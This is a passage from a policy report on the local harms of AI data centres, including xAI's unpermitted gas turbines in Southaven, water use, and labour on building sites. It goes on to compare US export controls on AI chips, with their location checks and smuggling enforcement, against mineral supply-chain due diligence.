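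xAI did apply for a permit for a different set of 41 permanent turbines with pollution controls. Hundreds of residents gathered in February 2026 to oppose it, and state regulators approved it unanimously three weeks later, according to Mississippi Free Press' *xAI gas turbines causing harm in Southaven, NAACP argues*. That permit does not cover the temporary turbines.

### What the neighbours breathe

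The nearest homes are half a mile from the Southaven plant and an elementary school is a mile away, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, a page by the NAACP's lawyers at Earthjustice. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* that about 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles are Black. Gaffney interviewed one neighbour, Taylor Logsdon, whose children say the noise keeps them awake and who doubts that the family could afford to move.

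The most reassuring evidence on air quality concerns Colossus 1. In *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, Batbaatar and colleagues modelled how exhaust from its turbines would spread. They estimated that fine particles, which cause most of the health damage from air pollution, would rise by about 1% in an area already above the national limit. Satellite data showed no significant change in these particles, and two days of ground measurements closely matched the model. But the model relied on xAI's reported emissions, and the closest neighbourhood studied was two and a half miles away. The results also don't cover Southaven, where xAI has installed far more turbines.

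Researchers at the University of Tennessee studied a different pollutant, nitrogen dioxide, at the request of TIME. They found that average levels in South Memphis rose by only 3% after June 2024, but peak levels right around the site rose by 79%. The 79% figure is weak evidence by itself, because a few windless days can raise a peak and the period counted as "after" starts three months before the data centre opened. The two studies do not contradict each other, since a higher peak can still be within the legal limit.

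According to the NAACP's brief, the Southaven plant's 33 turbines could release about 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, in a year. The next largest industrial source in the Memphis area released 743 tons. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets one plant's potential emissions against another's actual emissions. Still, the Southaven plant would have been the larger source even at a third of its potential, and it has since doubled its number of turbines.

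Harvard researcher Michael Cork projected that the 41 permanent turbines would cause tens of millions of dollars in health damage a year, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Analyzing air pollution health, economic risks from AI data centers*. For a gas-powered data centre in a densely populated part of Virginia, his team estimated 3.4 to 6.5 extra deaths a year and damage of $53 million to $99 million. That is about $15 million per death, so the dollar figures mostly reflect the value his team used for a life.

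Cork's estimates can be right even if pollution barely changes in any one neighbourhood, because a tiny extra risk spread over a large population still adds up to some deaths. But they are projections, not counts of people who fell ill. Permanent air monitors near both sites would give residents better evidence than another model, but the neighbourhoods closest to Colossus 1 had none when Batbaatar and colleagues did their work.

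### The lawsuits

The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups bring cases when regulators do not. It wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits and pollution controls, and to fine the company.

In June the US Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side and have it dismissed. DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, reports that the Defense Department called the data centre critical to national security. The court refused the Justice Department's request on 19 October. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss on 30 October and ruled that the turbines are not exempt from permits as "mobile sources". Brown accepted that Mississippi's regulator had told xAI the turbines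 were exempt, but held that the regulator's view did not bind the court.

These rulings let the case continue, but neither ordered xAI to turn anything off. The government has asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). Neighbours have also filed two proposed class actions. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* describes one over noise and home values in Southaven, and Akers's *Nashville attorney among representation in lawsuit involving Memphis xAI data center* reports the other, by Memphis residents.

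The fines may be too small to deter a company. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation, so a year-long violation would cost at most about $45 million. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the 495 megawatts from the first 27 turbines could support $5 billion to $6 billion in yearly revenue. Even if the court counted each turbine as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be about $1.2 billion a year. A company that expects that much revenue has a strong financial reason to start the turbines and argue about permits later, unless a court would shut them down quickly.

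### Electricity and household bills

Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA, which projects 1,000 by 2030 under governments' stated policies. Gaffney puts their share of US electricity at 4% to 5% and cites a projection of 9% to 17% by 2030.

Many developers plan to generate their own power because the grid cannot connect them soon enough. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants dedicated to data centres. By comparison, the IEA projects that all the world's data centres will draw an average of about 114 gigawatts in 2030. Many of these plants will probably never be built, or will run only part of the time.

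The evidence on how data centres affect household bills is mixed. In the eastern United States, the grid operator PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available, and customers cover the cost. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that data centres, including planned ones, added $9.3 billion to the cost for the year from June 2025. That is about $140 for each person in the region, although businesses pay part of it. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that US states with faster growth in demand between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises, because the fixed cost of the grid was spread over more sales.

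Both results make sense, because a large new customer can lower everyone's bills where the grid has spare capacity and raise them where the utility has to build new plants and lines. Past effects on bills are therefore a poor guide for regions running short of power.

Some developers now offer to pay the extra cost. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic will cover local electricity costs at new US data centres owned by the investors Macquarie and GIC. That could protect neighbours' bills, but it would not reduce exhaust. If regulators push developers to supply their own power to protect household bills, developers may install more gas turbines near homes.

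### Water, and a land dispute in Brazil

Data centres often use water for cooling, but the companies' reports make it hard to tell how much any one town supplies. Meta reported that its water use rose by 51% between 2020 and 2024, to 5,637 million litres, but left out the sites it leases. Google's figures for individual sites omit data centres that other companies run, and Amazon gave its water use per unit of power instead of a total.

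Wittenberg reports that xAI promised a plant in Memphis to reuse wastewater but delayed it, so Colossus 1 still uses the city's drinking water.

In Caucaia, in north-eastern Brazil, the dispute is about land as well as water. Mongabay's *Indigenous advocates push for rights protections around AI data centers* (2026) reports that the Anacé, an Indigenous people, filed a complaint in 2025 asking federal authorities to cancel a $10 billion TikTok data centre on land the Anacé regard as theirs. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* reports that local communities also want licensing suspended because they fear for their water supply. But the Anacé have no official title to the land, and the developers hold the required authorisations from the local water department, according to Derechos Digitales' *Input on technologies related to climate change* (2026).

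Due diligence here requires more than the permits do. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should respect human rights even where the authorities fail to protect them. Brazil has also ratified an international convention that protects Indigenous peoples' rights to land they traditionally occupy, whether or not they hold title. TikTok should therefore make sure the Anacé are properly consulted before construction and be prepared to change the site or the design.

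### Deaths and debts on building sites

Nobody knows how many people die building data centres in the United States, because official statistics do not count data centres separately from other commercial buildings. Across all US construction, about 10 in every 100,000 workers die on the job each year, nearly three times the rate for all workers. Data centre sites could be more dangerous than average because of tight deadlines and high-voltage equipment, or safer because their owners can afford good safety staff.

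Evidence on migrant labour is also indirect. Migrants do most of the building work in the Gulf states, where OpenAI and its partners are building a large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Rights groups have long documented recruitment debts and dangerous heat on Gulf construction sites, but their findings do not show how common either is on data centre projects.

The customer could check working conditions on a data-centre building site more easily than at a mine, since it knows the site and can get a list of contractors. It could require the contractors to report every death and serious injury. It could also make them repay workers' recruitment fees, as some electronics buyers already require of their factories.

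### Tools that communities already have

A permit is the strongest of these tools because the operator cannot legally build or run the equipment without one. Permits work badly when the regulator grants an exemption or leaves out health costs. In Fluvanna County, Virginia, the planning commission recommended refusing a gas plant expansion after a public discussion shaped by Cork's analysis. So health estimates can influence a decision if they are available before the vote.

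The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report each year on their energy and water use, waste heat, renewable power and some measures of computing capacity. But the EU database publishes only totals, and operators can leave trade secrets out of what they publish themselves, so a resident may learn how much water a country's data centres use but not how much the one next door uses. Publishing each site's figures would fix this at almost no cost.

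The OECD's *Public Backlash Over AI Data Center Expansion in Canada* (2026) reports that some Canadian cities have paused new data centres. A local moratorium gives officials time to write rules on noise, water and backup generators before the next application, but it does little to help people living beside an operating data centre.

Community agreements can cover matters that permits leave out, such as local hiring, payments for sound insulation or a limit on the data centre's use of drinking water. They need deadlines and penalties to be effective. If xAI had signed a contract to open its water reuse plant by a certain date, Memphis could have claimed damages for the delay.

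People harmed by a multinational company can also complain under the OECD Guidelines, which are broader than the OECD's advice on minerals. Every government that follows the Guidelines must set up a National Contact Point to help resolve disputes, according to OECD Watch's *The OECD Guidelines and complaints*. The UK National Contact Point's *Make a complaint about a multinational enterprise* says that affected communities, unions and campaign groups can complain, but that the Guidelines are only recommendations.

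Brazil follows the Guidelines, so the Anacé could use this procedure without first proving that they own the land. It would be more useful to them than to residents of Southaven, who can already ask a court to order a shutdown.

### Duties for tenants, lenders and power suppliers

Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1's computing capacity, for $1.25 billion a month according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). It agreed to the deal in May 2026, well after the county issued its permit, so it did not cause the earlier unpermitted pollution. Scott (2026) reports in *SpaceX Becomes A "Neo Cloud" Landlord* that Anthropic also uses Colossus 2. If so, Anthropic's connection to harm is more serious, because that site's turbines were running without permits when the deal became public.

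Under the UN Guiding Principles, a data-centre tenant is at least linked to pollution from the power plant that runs its servers, so it should use its leverage to reduce the harm. If the tenant rents more capacity knowing that this will keep unpermitted turbines running, there is a good argument that it contributes to the harm and should help compensate the neighbours.

A tenant has the most leverage before it signs. It could ask for each generator's permit, continuous emissions data and a lower rent if the operator breaks the terms. A tenant short of computing power may hesitate to insist. But SpaceX also needed a customer, since it had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres, according to Constantin.

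A promise to obey all applicable laws would not be enough. xAI had a letter from the regulator calling its turbines exempt, which could have satisfied a tenant who only checked the paperwork, much as a smelter's audit certificate satisfies electronics companies. The tenant would also need to ask what the turbines emit and who lives nearby. From July 2029, the EU's due diligence directive will require the largest AI companies to ask such questions.

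Lenders can make similar demands before releasing money, but that directive does not require banks to examine the projects they finance. The UK National Contact Point's *Initial assessment* (2025) of a case brought by a trade union shows that a complaint under the OECD Guidelines can name a bank. Lenders have less leverage over a company with other sources of money, such as SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public. Macquarie and GIC will have more control over Anthropic's new sites because they will own them, so it makes sense to hold them to an owner's standard.

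The operator's duties should also extend to firms that supply its power. At Southaven, an xAI subsidiary owns the power plant, so xAI cannot treat the pollution as a supplier's responsibility. Other data centres buy electricity from utilities or independent gas plants, and a tenant can find out which ones supply its site. Better Data Center Project traced Anthropic's power sources from outside the company and estimated that generating its power could produce 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028.

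Turbine suppliers might help enforce permit rules, since three manufacturers make most of the world's large gas turbines and could refuse to deliver to a site without a permit. This would work less well for trailer-mounted turbines like those at Southaven, which are available from more manufacturers and from rental firms.

### Jobs, taxes and cleaner designs

Developers and their supporters argue that a strict regulator can deprive a poor area of its best chance of investment. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, has defended xAI's project by pointing to jobs, a $20 billion investment and electricity rates, according to DeSoto County News.

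The tax argument for data centres is stronger than the jobs argument. Construction employs many people for a year or two, but a finished data centre needs few staff for its cost. Its expensive servers can raise a lot of property tax, which a small town could spend on schools. Many US states give up part of the tax benefit by exempting the equipment from sales tax. Officials should publish the exemptions alongside the promised revenue, so residents can see what they would get in return for the noise and exhaust.

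Cleaner designs are a good reason to approve a project with conditions. The permitted Southaven fleet would emit almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, about a sixth of what the 33 turbines there in April 2026 could emit. Closed-loop cooling uses much less water. After a Chilean environmental court ordered a review of Google's permit for a data centre in Santiago, the company said it would redesign the site to use air cooling. Air cooling usually takes more electricity, so it can move the harm again. Cork also suggests sending computing work to sites with plenty of solar or wind power, which would reduce pollution without new equipment.

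### Do refused projects move?

xAI's move to Southaven looks like displacement to a place with weaker rules, though the company may have chosen the site mainly because it was close to Colossus 2. xAI bought the land in the same month that Tennessee officials issued a permit for only 15 turbines at Colossus 1, and Mississippi exempted the Southaven turbines within days. The turbines emit their exhaust in Mississippi to supply electricity to Tennessee. But the Tennessee county had been lenient too, and the timing alone cannot show which reason mattered more.

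Nobody can say how often a local refusal reduces harm and how often it moves the harm to another town. To find out, researchers would need to follow every project that officials refused or delayed, including those the developer abandoned. They would record where each developer built next, how strict the rules were there and how many people lived nearby. They would also need to compare these projects with approved ones, since developers often consider several locations at once.

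If a community refuses a data centre, the developer is likely to build elsewhere in some cases, because most AI training does not need to happen near the people who use the model. But the developer needs land, water and a great deal of power, which limits where it can go. A refusal could do some good by moving turbines from a crowded suburb to an empty area, where fewer people would breathe the exhaust. One advantage of a duty on the tenant over a local moratorium is that it would still apply wherever the developer built next.

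## Export controls on AI chips and what they share with due diligence

Export controls on AI chips are a kind of downstream due diligence. A company that sells advanced chips has to find out who will use them and where, watch for warning signs, and refuse the sale if they point to a forbidden buyer. Supply-chain due diligence involves the same company checking upstream, in the mines and factories that supply it. The US government enforces these duties very unequally. A person who deliberately breaks the export rules can go to prison, while a company that skips due diligence on its minerals has faced little risk of SEC enforcement since 2017.

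### What control over compute is for

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made an early case for compute governance, which means steering AI by controlling its hardware. The 19 authors came from OpenAI, universities and research institutes. They argue that AI depends on data, algorithms and compute, and that compute is the easiest of these to control because it is physical.

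They give four reasons. Compute is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a chip, whereas a trained model is a file that people can copy. It is countable, because officials can count chips and add up their speeds. Its supply is also concentrated, because only a few companies can design advanced chips, make them, or build the machines that print them.

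Refined tantalum shares some of these properties. A seller can withhold it, anyone can weigh it, and relatively few companies refine it. But nobody can tell from the powder which mine the ore came from or who taxed the miner.

Detection has limits even for AI hardware. A large data centre is easy to find, but it is harder to establish what runs inside it. xAI's power plant in Southaven was visible, yet the state regulator counted more than twice as many turbines as the company had acknowledged.

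Sastry and colleagues describe three uses for this control. It can show governments who is developing powerful AI, for example through a registry of chips or reports from cloud companies on large training runs. It can change who gets compute, and so which AI systems people build and how fast. It can also help enforce rules, for instance by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run before the chips will carry it out.

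The authors disagree about which of these measures are desirable. They warn that compute governance could invade privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. It could also become less effective as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. They therefore recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, much as European due diligence law exempts companies below a certain size.

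### Know your customer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. It began restricting advanced AI chips in October 2022, mainly to keep China from using them for military purposes and for developing leading AI models. BIS uses the term "due diligence" in its own rules, as in the January 2025 rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*.

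An exporter has to know its customer and what the customer will do with the goods. Warning signs include an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business and a buyer who won't explain where the chips will run. US export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so a seller cannot escape liability by avoiding questions. Under Section 1502, by contrast, a company can report that it could not determine where its metal came from and keep selling.

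An exporter that learns a buyer has diverted its chips generally may not service or support them. It can reduce any penalty it faces by disclosing its part in the diversion to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require chipmakers with export licences to report credible evidence of diversion.

The clearest example of downstream due diligence is BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200, and chips of similar or lower power, to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. To qualify, the exporter must certify that it will ship no more than half as many chips of that model to China and Macau as to US customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote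 users from China and seven other places.

A US-based laboratory must also test the chips before they leave the country. It may have no financial interest in any party to the deal, and it chooses which chips to sample. Mineral checks have mostly lacked this independence. ITSCI earns a levy on every tonne it tags, and the traders who cite chemical tests of their coltan pick the samples themselves. But the chip tests only check that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter declared, and cannot show where the chips will be a year later.

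The January rule thus roughly matches four of the OECD's five steps: procedures, risk assessment, a decision on whether to trade, and outside checks. It lacks the fifth, public reporting. Exporters send their answers to BIS, which suits a security agency but leaves journalists and campaigners with nothing to examine.

### The rules and bills in late 2026

The table shows the main US measures as they stood on 5 December 2026.

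| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 rule | Lets BIS approve H200-class sales to China case by case | In force, but Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s |
| November 2026 rule | Requires licences for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and for most chip shipments to five more countries | In force since 19 November; open to comment until 19 January 2027 |
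| AI Overwatch Act | Would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block other licences | Bill |
| Chip Security Act | Would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Bill |
| MATCH Act | Would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies to adopt matching controls | Bill |

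The November rule extends the controls from selling chips to renting them out. BIS (2026) explained that companies could otherwise get around the restrictions by remotely using data centres in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who ships covered chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

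A chip's score in these units is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. A large AI data centre can hold more than a hundred times as many. Operators already renting out more than the threshold must get a licence by mid-February 2027.

The rule also applies to a covered chip inside a foreign-made server, however small its share of the server's value. The Uyghur forced labour ban is similarly strict, since one capacitor from a listed company can bar a whole server.

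AI chip exports to five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand) now need licences because of the risk of diversion. Qualifying customers with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. Microsoft could therefore probably equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian cloud company would need one.

Chip factories have to check their customers as well. If an unapproved company orders an advanced processor, the factory must presume that the processor is a restricted data-centre chip, and the November rule leaves fewer ways to show otherwise. Customs similarly presumes that goods from Xinjiang were made with forced labour unless the importer shows otherwise.

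BIS has to enforce the November rule but did not write it. The announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. The rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. BIS published that system in January 2025 and stopped enforcing it four months later, so companies have reason to wonder how long the present rules will last.

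The three bills are close to becoming law. Senator Jim Banks had put the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's annual defence bill by July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for all three for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last the bills needed to go into the final package, which Congress still has to pass.

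### Smuggling and Jensen Huang's testimony

Scott announced that support shortly before opening a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), Huang told the committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang had never before acknowledged that smugglers were taking Nvidia's advanced chips to China.

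The admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, because Nvidia had a strong reason to play it down, but it doesn't show how many chips are smuggled. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency citing US reports. That figure is only alleged, but it is about what Nvidia earned from legal sales of weaker chips in China in its latest quarter.

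The smuggling broadly resembles the trade in Rubaya's coltan, in that intermediaries move the goods through a third country and the paperwork names an acceptable origin or destination. In an opening statement, Scott also cited reports that Chinese developers remotely use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Remote use was not necessarily illegal before November, so it should not be counted with smuggled servers.

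The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. Many companies give a similar explanation in their conflict minerals filings. The excuse is weaker for chips, because Nvidia starts with a product it designed and sold, while a company tracing its tantalum has to work backwards through smelters that mix ore from different sources.

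### How a location check works

Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every chip that leaves the United States to carry a tag showing which country it went to. Miners and traders in Central Africa already use tags to trace minerals. The Chip Security Act would allow chips to be tracked through site inspections, statements from the companies that have them, or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

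A statement from the company would be the least reliable evidence. If BIS accepted one without checking it, the law would do little more than the questionnaires that electronics companies send their suppliers. Inspections are better, but they take staff, and someone can move the chips after the inspector leaves.

A signal is harder to fake. In one common design, a trusted computer sends a message to the chip and measures the delay before the reply. The chip replies at once, using a secret key to prove its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can be at most about 100 kilometres away, because that time covers the round trip. Delays in equipment make the true distance shorter than this limit.

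The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, says such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but it may not distinguish Singapore from data centres just across the water in the Malaysian state of Johor.

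Bill Foster, a House Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives privately agreed they could meet its requirements. They put nothing in writing, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Some supporters may also have a commercial interest in the bill, as Sputnik reports that three companies that wrote to Congress in favour of it develop location-tracking technology.

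On 30 November Nvidia announced, on its own initiative, that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. It gave no date for the requirement. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold. Nvidia will also continue visiting customers to check that products are where they should be.

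None of these checks shows who is using a chip. A server in Johor can report its position correctly while a Chinese developer runs a model on it. To find out who the user is, regulators have to rely on the operator's customer records, just as auditors have to rely on a smelter's purchase records to find out what happened at the mine.

### The two regimes compared

| | Mineral due diligence | Chip export controls |
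|---|---|---|
| Control point | Smelters, many of them in China | Chip designers and factories, mostly in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea |
| Object traced | Ore, which loses its identity in the smelter | Individual chips, and the companies that rent them |
| Penalty | Under Section 1502, only for failing to report properly; under the EU directive, fines of up to 3% of turnover from 2029 | Up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations; civil fines of up to twice the value of the deal |
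| Budget | ITSCI had about $8 million in 2025, mostly from a levy on ore | BIS had about $190 million in fiscal 2025 for all its export controls |
| Displacement | To gold, Rwanda, less careful buyers or looting | To third countries, rented compute or Chinese-made chips |

The budgets are not strictly comparable, since ITSCI only tags ore in Central Africa and BIS controls everything from chips to aircraft parts. Taxpayers fund the search for diverted chips, while companies near the mines, and probably the miners themselves, pay for most of the tags on ore.

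Export controls also benefit from the scarcity of AI chips. A neocloud that needs Nvidia's chips will accept a tracking tool as a condition of getting them. Nvidia can't put the same pressure on TSMC, and it has no direct dealings with smelters. It therefore has much more power over its customers than over most firms upstream, but due diligence law relies on its influence over the upstream firms.

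Better control has not prevented displacement. The November rule is a response to Chinese demand moving to data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the compute they provide to Chinese companies from the rest, a lawful version of what solar companies did with Xinjiang polysilicon. Counts of refused licences or seized chips miss displacement, as do counts of tagged sacks of ore. Researchers would need to estimate all the compute available to Chinese developers, including rented and Chinese-made chips, before and after each rule.

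### Could the two regimes share records?

Several proposals could connect chip controls with the treatment of workers and residents. Few of them come from published plans.

| Proposal | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| An international registry of AI chips | Sastry and colleagues |
| Reports by cloud companies and AI developers on compute used for training | Sastry and colleagues |
| Labour and mineral data in either of these | Inference from how the two regimes work |
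| Human rights conditions on access to Congolese mines through the US partnership | Inference from the Rubaya evidence |
| Slower growth in compute | Sastry and colleagues list control over the pace of AI as a possible use of compute governance; using it to reduce harm in mines and factories is an inference |

A registry would record each chip's identity, maker, owner and location. Adding the factories that packaged the chip and assembled the server would take little extra work, because the manufacturers already know both. Anyone with access could then link a data centre to the plants that supplied it and ask whether those plants had repaid their migrant workers' recruitment fees. An international registry would also cover servers that cloud companies keep for their own use, which the SEC staff's answer about cruise ships lets them leave out of their conflict minerals reports.

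The registry would track minerals poorly because most of the tantalum is in capacitors on the board, and each capacitor contains metal from mixed batches. A chip's entry could list the capacitor maker and the smelters that supplied it, but most entries would probably repeat the long list that Nvidia already files.

The registry could instead help researchers estimate how much tantalum AI uses. If it recorded a million H100s, and each board carried up to 25 tantalum capacitors, the boards would contain up to 25 million capacitors. Researchers could multiply that number by the weight of tantalum in each capacitor to estimate the total, which would help them judge how much AI demand raises the price of Rubaya's ore.

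Reports on data centres could be more useful, because the harm happens at the site. A government that already asks an operator how much compute it runs could also ask how many generators it has, whether each has a permit, how much water it uses and how many workers died during construction. The operator can answer these questions without consulting its suppliers. In Southaven, neighbours would not have needed an aerial survey if the operator had reported its number of generators.

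Secrecy is the main obstacle because due diligence depends on outsiders reading the reports, and Sastry and colleagues warn that compute reporting could leak strategic and commercial information. A government could keep customer names and exact chip counts confidential while publishing each site's emissions, water use and injuries. If it classified the whole record, workers and residents could not use it.

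### Do both regimes burden the same suppliers?

Export controls and due diligence overlap most at the companies that package chips and assemble servers. Morrison Foerster advises chip factories and packaging companies, among others, to promptly reassess their customer checks. Some of the same companies already undergo labour audits under the electronics industry's code and answer questionnaires about smelters. Martin (2026) writes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia's new requirements have implications for its sales partners abroad, particularly in Malaysia and Singapore.

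Official estimates of the burden are lower than the length of the rules suggests. BIS expects its January rule to add 100 licence applications a year, at about half an hour each. That half hour can only cover filling in the form, because arranging the laboratory tests and identifying a buyer's remote users will take far longer.

There is no good evidence that export checks have displaced labour checks. TSMC and Foxconn can afford both, and different staff usually do them, with customs lawyers handling exports and others interviewing migrant workers about their debts. A small reseller or packaging plant has fewer resources. If its managers have time for only one set of questions, they will answer the ones about exports, because export violations can lead to prison.

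Buyers could reduce the duplication by agreeing on a single record of who owns each plant, what it makes and which subcontractors work there, since both kinds of check need this information. Auditors should keep their interviews with workers separate from export-control checks, because a migrant who thinks the interviewer is also investigating smuggling for a foreign government has good reason to say little.

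### The race for secure supply

Governments that treat chips as a security matter also want secure supplies of the minerals in them. This can weaken human rights conditions, because a buyer worried about shortages is less willing to suspend a supplier. China's rare earth licences increased that worry.

The United States and Congo signed a strategic partnership on 4 December 2025, the day the presidents of Congo and Rwanda signed their US-brokered accords in Washington. Congo agreed to set aside a reserve of mining assets and give American and allied investors an early chance to bid for them. This gives the US government a stake in Congolese mines that it did not have when Congress passed Section 1502.

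That stake could help miners. An American company that invests in a mine can see who guards it and how the workers are treated, which a buyer of tantalum powder cannot. The United States also has more reason to press Rwanda to stop supporting M23, since nobody can invest in a mine that rebels control. US sanctions on coltan traders show that the government will sometimes act against the trade despite some risk to supply.

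The risks are just as clear. French Hill and Bill Huizenga have already cited the accords as a possible reason to end Section 1502. Industrial mines also need far fewer people than hand-dug ones, so if an investor took over Rubaya, about 10,000 diggers could lose their work, and the investor could still report an orderly, conflict-free mine.

The accords also envisage legal mineral supply chains linking Congo and Rwanda. If Rwandan plants could openly process Congolese coltan, exporters would have less reason to falsify its origin, but a rebel group could still tax the ore at the pit. The agreement would need checks at the mines as well as at the border.

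Agreements with other suppliers have the same tension. In February 2024 the European Union signed a memorandum on raw materials with Rwanda that promised better traceability and action against smuggling. M23 captured Rubaya ten weeks later, and Rwanda's coltan exports kept rising. In February 2025 the European Parliament called on the EU to suspend the memorandum. The promise of traceability evidently did little while the EU had no agreed point for ending cooperation.

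In October 2025 the United States and Australia agreed to invest in each other's critical minerals projects and to speed up or deregulate permits for mining and processing. Faster permitting is less dangerous in Australia than in Congo because Australian courts and inspectors can catch some of the problems a quicker review might miss. But the agreement addresses permits mainly as a source of delay, even though they may be the best protection for people living near a mine.

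Governments could attach conditions to access instead of relying on general promises. For example, they could require an investor in Congolese coltan to publish each mine's output, allow independent chemical tests and keep a legal place for hand miners. These conditions follow from the failures at Rubaya. They would also serve security, because a government can't know how secure its tantalum supply is without knowing where the tantalum comes from.

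### Would slower growth in computing reduce the harm?

Limiting the construction of data centres would prevent some of the human costs of AI compute, mainly the air pollution from turbines and the strain on water supplies near the sites. Sastry and colleagues discuss changing the pace of AI progress as a way to manage AI, but a limit on new data centres would have this side effect whatever its purpose.

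The effect at the mines would be much weaker, because new data centres account for only a few per cent of expected demand for rare earths, and most copper goes to other uses. A chip factory with fewer AI orders might use the same lines and chemicals to make processors for phones and cars instead.

For coltan, the result would depend on who lost the income. If slower growth in AI cut sales from Rubaya by a tenth, or 12 tonnes a month, M23 would lose $84,000 a month in tax at $7 a kilo. If employment fell in proportion, about 1,000 diggers would also lose their work. The 2011 boycott showed that such losses can harm families, and armed groups that lost money then turned to looting and gold.

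Limits on the quality of chips could increase the harm. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 has more than twice the raw speed of the H200. A developer limited to H200s would need more than twice as many chips for the same work, along with more boards and capacitors and probably more electricity. If the controls instead lead Chinese companies to make their own chips, production moves to factories that Western buyers and regulators can hardly inspect.

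A cap on the total compute of a large data centre would avoid the first of these problems, because it would give operators no reason to choose weaker chips. Governments would still have to apply the cap widely, or developers would build elsewhere. Reducing harm in mines is a poor reason to adopt a cap when cheaper measures, such as combining smelters' purchase records, would address that harm directly.

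### The case for keeping the aims apart

Export controls depend on cooperation from governments and companies that have their own reasons to hesitate. A chipmaker in Malaysia that might accept location checks could refuse them if they came with questions about its workers. Human rights advocates, by contrast, worry that a government will use abuses as a pretext and lose interest in them once it has a trade deal. The US polysilicon duties of December 2026 illustrate this concern, because they apply to solar panels whether or not forced labour was used to make them.

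Chip rules also change quickly, as the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule shows. If companies collected labour data only because a chip rule required it, they could stop as soon as BIS dropped the rule.

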